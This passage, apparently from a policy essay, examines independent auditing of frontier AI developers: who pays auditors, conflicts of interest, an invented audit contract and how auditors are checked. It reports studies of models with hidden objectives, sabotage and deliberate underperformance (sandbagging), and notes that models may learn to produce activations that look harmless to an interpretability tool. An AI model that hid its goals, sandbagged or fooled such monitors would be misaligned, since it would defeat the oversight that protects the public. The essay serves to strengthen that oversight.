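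"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. At these levels the auditor can catch mistakes and careless work, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor would probably succeed. Level 4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources. The paper estimates that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment begins soon.

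An auditor needs roughly level 3 access to judge what a model pursues, although some work on internals begins at level 2. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report did not by itself include the model testing that level 1 requires.

The scheme also covers the whole company, because an auditor can judge one model correctly and still be wrong about the developer. The developer might give the auditor its best-behaved public model while using a riskier one internally. The developer might also change the tools or filters around a model the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

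### Who should pay

Under one group of proposals, developers would still pay their auditors, but the auditors would need a government licence. Weil (2026) describes the main supporters of these proposals in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies to hold developers to them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Several bills call the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

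Supporters say that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private bodies could hire experts and change their methods quickly, and competition would push them to improve.

Weil, a law professor, replies that competition would instead push private certification bodies to be lenient, because developers would choose the body most likely to approve their models. The government could revoke a lenient body's licence, but recognising leniency would require the expertise that the private bodies were supposed to provide. The problem would be worse if certification also protected developers from lawsuits, as a failed California bill proposed.

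Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. As in Joshua Ronen's plan for company accounts, an insurer would pay for the harm if it underestimated a risk and lose the customer if it overestimated it. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with backing from fire insurers.

Insurance works less well for extreme losses. An insurer with $10 billion cannot lose more than that, even if a disaster costs $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to charge for the other $990 billion. Weil accepts this and wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and the government to watch the risks that premiums don't cover. He adds that precautions against smaller losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, also make catastrophes less likely. But a hidden objective might cause no insured losses for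 years and then a very large one, so the premium would be a poor guide to the danger.

A levy would avoid dependence on any single developer. Each developer would pay into a pool, and the pool's manager would choose the auditors, as in the Gujarat trial. If six developers paid $3 million each, the $18 million would cover a level 2 audit of each at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate and leave $12 million for longer or deeper work. The manager would have to resist pressure to set fees too low, as they were for English council audits.

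Governments could also employ the testers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. A government tester does not need the developer's fee, but its budget depends on politicians who may want the country's AI companies to succeed.

Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball, Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom, recommend no single payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But they say funding by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to engage auditors themselves by the same date. Level 3 also requires payment from someone other than the developer, so no audit can reach it until somebody chooses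 another source of money.

For an audit of a model's internals, the strongest option seems to be a levy that funds a common pool, with auditors assigned and paid from that pool. Insurance depends on harm appearing and leading to claims, while a pool can pay for careful work even if nobody ever discovers whether the auditor was right. The Gujarat trial supports this choice, although it tested assigned auditors and pooled payment together with other reforms.

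### Building the tools and then auditing with them

Some of the people best able to audit a model's internals also build the tools for doing it. A developer might hire an interpretability company to build a system that flags deceptive reasoning, and later ask the same company to audit the model with that system.

A company that audits a model after selling the developer tools to inspect it faces the self-review threat, because reporting that a tool missed something means admitting that it sold a faulty product. The company may also want to sell the developer more tools. Under the logic of section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an auditor could recommend improvements to the developer's tools but not build them. Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and other services.

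An auditor needs some way to read activations, so a complete ban on using its own tools would go too far. A better rule would let an auditor build tools at its own expense and use them on every client, but forbid it from selling them to a developer it audits. The auditor could also buy tools from a third company. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used sparse autoencoders made by Goodfire.

An auditor that borrows a developer's interpretability tool first has to check that the tool works. The auditor could test the tool on models with planted objectives that the developer has never seen. It should also ask whether the developer used the tool during training. If the developer kept adjusting the model until the tool stopped reporting problems, the model may only have learned to produce activations that the tool classifies as harmless.

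### Shares, job moves and rotation

Many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that employed them. Most of these companies have been private, which makes their shares hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in the company they audit, and would make everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Their proposal is more lenient than the SEC's rules for company auditors, to avoid excluding too many of the few people who can do the work.

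They make a similar compromise on job moves. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of the developer could work on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. The recent employee might then do most of the work while the official lead merely signs the report, so the published report should say who carried out the main tests.

Moves from evaluators to developers need at least as much attention as moves the other way, since developers can often pay far more than nonprofits. Brian Sweet's move to KPMG also showed how much inside information an inspector can take to a new employer. An evaluator who joined a developer would know which tests his former colleagues used and which behaviour they tended to miss.

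A developer that had to rotate auditors every few years might soon run out of good ones, because so few organisations are qualified. Specialist nonprofits and government institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

Changing the lead auditor is easier, and it may lose less useful knowledge than it does in accounting. A company's warehouses and contracts stay much the same from year to year, so an experienced partner's knowledge remains useful. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and some of an auditor's knowledge goes out of date just as quickly, but friendships with the developer's staff last longer. A lead auditor could therefore leave after two or three years, while a reviewer from another organisation stays on to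 explain past decisions. Universities could also supply more auditors, since many academic researchers have the technical skills and don't work for a developer.

### Checking the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and remove those who fail. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and audit industries. Several governments could appoint members, which would make it harder for any one government to do what the SEC has done to the PCAOB's board.

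One suggested method is for a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. This would be easier for AI models than for factories or company accounts. In Gujarat the pollution could change between measurements, while a stored copy of a model's weights stays the same. A second auditor could examine the same model years later with better tools, provided the developer had kept a copy.

Suppose the oversight body repeats one audit in five, and a repeat exposes a dishonest audit half the time. A dishonest auditor would then face a 10 per cent chance of exposure. That is above the 6.4 per cent threshold in the earlier example, so repeating audits at this rate could deter dishonesty if the penalties were comparable.

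A second audit that also finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. If two auditors each have a 13 per cent chance of finding a hidden objective, as Anthropic's agent did in 2025, and their results are independent, both will miss it 76 per cent of the time. Auditors who use the same tools will tend to miss the same things, which makes the true figure higher.

The oversight body could also test auditors by giving them a mixture of normal models and models with planted faults. Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), using three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

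The agent had found clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts but lost it when summarising about 2,100 of them. An inspector should therefore read a sample of the original transcripts as well as the auditor's summary. The exam was easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the human auditor was an Anthropic employee who does the same job in the company's real audits.

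Exams partly answer Weil's objection that a regulator would need great expertise to recognise a lenient auditor. Marking an exam with known answers takes less expertise than judging a real model, although somebody still has to design a realistic exam.

### An invented contract

In an invented example, a nonprofit evaluator called Northlight has a budget of $15 million a year. Corvid, an AI developer, pays $3 million of this for audits of its models' internals.

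Northlight gets 20 per cent of its income from Corvid. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's annual worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. By this measure, Northlight is about 35 times as dependent on its client as Andersen was, although Enron mattered far more to the partners who worked on its audit than to the firm as a whole. If each Northlight employee costs $300,000 a year, ten people would lose their jobs if Corvid left.

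To bring Corvid's share down to the accountants' 15 per cent threshold at the same fee, Northlight would need a budget of $20 million. To reach 10 per cent, which some rules use instead, it would need $30 million. With so few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher limit. The contract then has to provide some of the protection that a wider range of clients would have given. It might say:

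1. **Appointment.** Corvid's independent directors appoint Northlight for a single term of three years. They may end it early only if an outside arbitrator finds that Northlight has seriously broken the contract. Northlight may not audit Corvid again for three years after the term ends.
2. **Payment.** Before work begins, Corvid deposits $9 million with a trustee, who pays Northlight $3 million a year whatever it finds.
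3. **Access.** Northlight may examine the weights, activations, training data and earlier versions of every model that Corvid uses, including unreleased ones. Corvid provides enough computing power and answers requests within ten days. Northlight's report lists every refusal.
4. **Tests.** Corvid may not watch Northlight's tests, keep them or train on them.
5. **Other services.** Northlight sells nothing else to Corvid during the term or for two years afterwards.
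6. **Staff.** Nobody on the audit owns Corvid shares. Anyone who discusses a job with Corvid leaves the audit at once, and the lead auditor waits two years before joining the company.
7. **Publication.** Corvid has 14 days to point out factual errors and request redactions. Northlight decides the conclusions, and the arbitrator settles disputes over redactions. The public report states whether the missing evidence would change a reader's view of the risk.
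8. **Records.** Corvid keeps the audited weights for ten years and Northlight keeps its working papers, so that another auditor can repeat the work.

Under an ordinary annual contract, Corvid could respond to a critical first report by hiring another auditor, and Northlight would lose $3 million a year. Under this contract, Northlight still receives the remaining $6 million, and it has no chance of renewal that a critical report could put at risk. It also has three years to find other clients.

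The publication clause builds on existing practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's support for assessors who publish detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The draft keeps a similar review but lets someone outside both organisations make the final decision on redactions. Under such a clause, Anthropic could not have decided alone in November which of METR's evidence to remove.

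The contract protects a lazy auditor as well as an honest one, which makes repeat audits more important. It also leaves Northlight with a reason to go easy on Corvid, because other developers will notice how Northlight treats Corvid, and Northlight will need one of them as a client when the term ends. Only a pool or a regulator that assigns auditors would remove that pressure.

### Where independence does not help

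In DeAngelo's terms, the safeguards above make an auditor more likely to report a problem but do little to help it discover one. If an auditor can discover only 13 per cent of hidden objectives, it can report at most 13 per cent of them, however independent it is.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would discover such an objective with probability d, the chance that the model still has one after a clean report is:

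0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × d)

| Auditor | Chance of discovery | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every model | 0% | 10.0% |
| Honest, with the success rate of Anthropic's single agent in 2025 | 13% | 8.8% |
| Honest, with the success rate of the combined agents | 42% | 6.1% |
| Honest, with much better methods | 95% | 0.6% |

An honest auditor using the weakest of these methods reduces the estimated risk by little more than one percentage point compared with an auditor who approves everything.

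Real discovery rates may be even lower, because researchers measured these rates on objectives they had planted themselves. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with white-box tools after some training methods than after others.

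The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers. The size of the effect may differ in frontier models, which are far larger than the models tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted behaviour will help with behaviour that arises naturally.

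Auditors can also fail to identify models that deliberately underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a team trying to identify such models classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after it was allowed to retrain them.

Mistakes in financial audits are often discovered eventually, because a company restates its accounts or because one that invented its profits runs out of cash. An AI model has no equivalent of a bank balance that must eventually agree with the accounts. A hidden objective might affect its behaviour only in rare situations, or the developer might retire the model before anyone noticed. If the model did cause harm, investigators might blame a user or an ordinary software fault.

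Without later corrections, nobody can tell which auditors are good, and insurers cannot learn what to charge. Penalties also deter less, because even a very large one has little effect if the chance of exposure is close to zero.

An auditor can still certify narrower claims. It can confirm that the developer released the same weights it tested, ran the safety tests it described, and monitors the models its own staff use. It can also publish how many planted objectives it found and missed in its own exams. If its methods cannot show what objectives the model pursues, it should disclaim an opinion on them. Whoever commissions the audit should decide beforehand whether the developer may release a model after a disclaimer, because with current methods an honest auditor will often have to give one.
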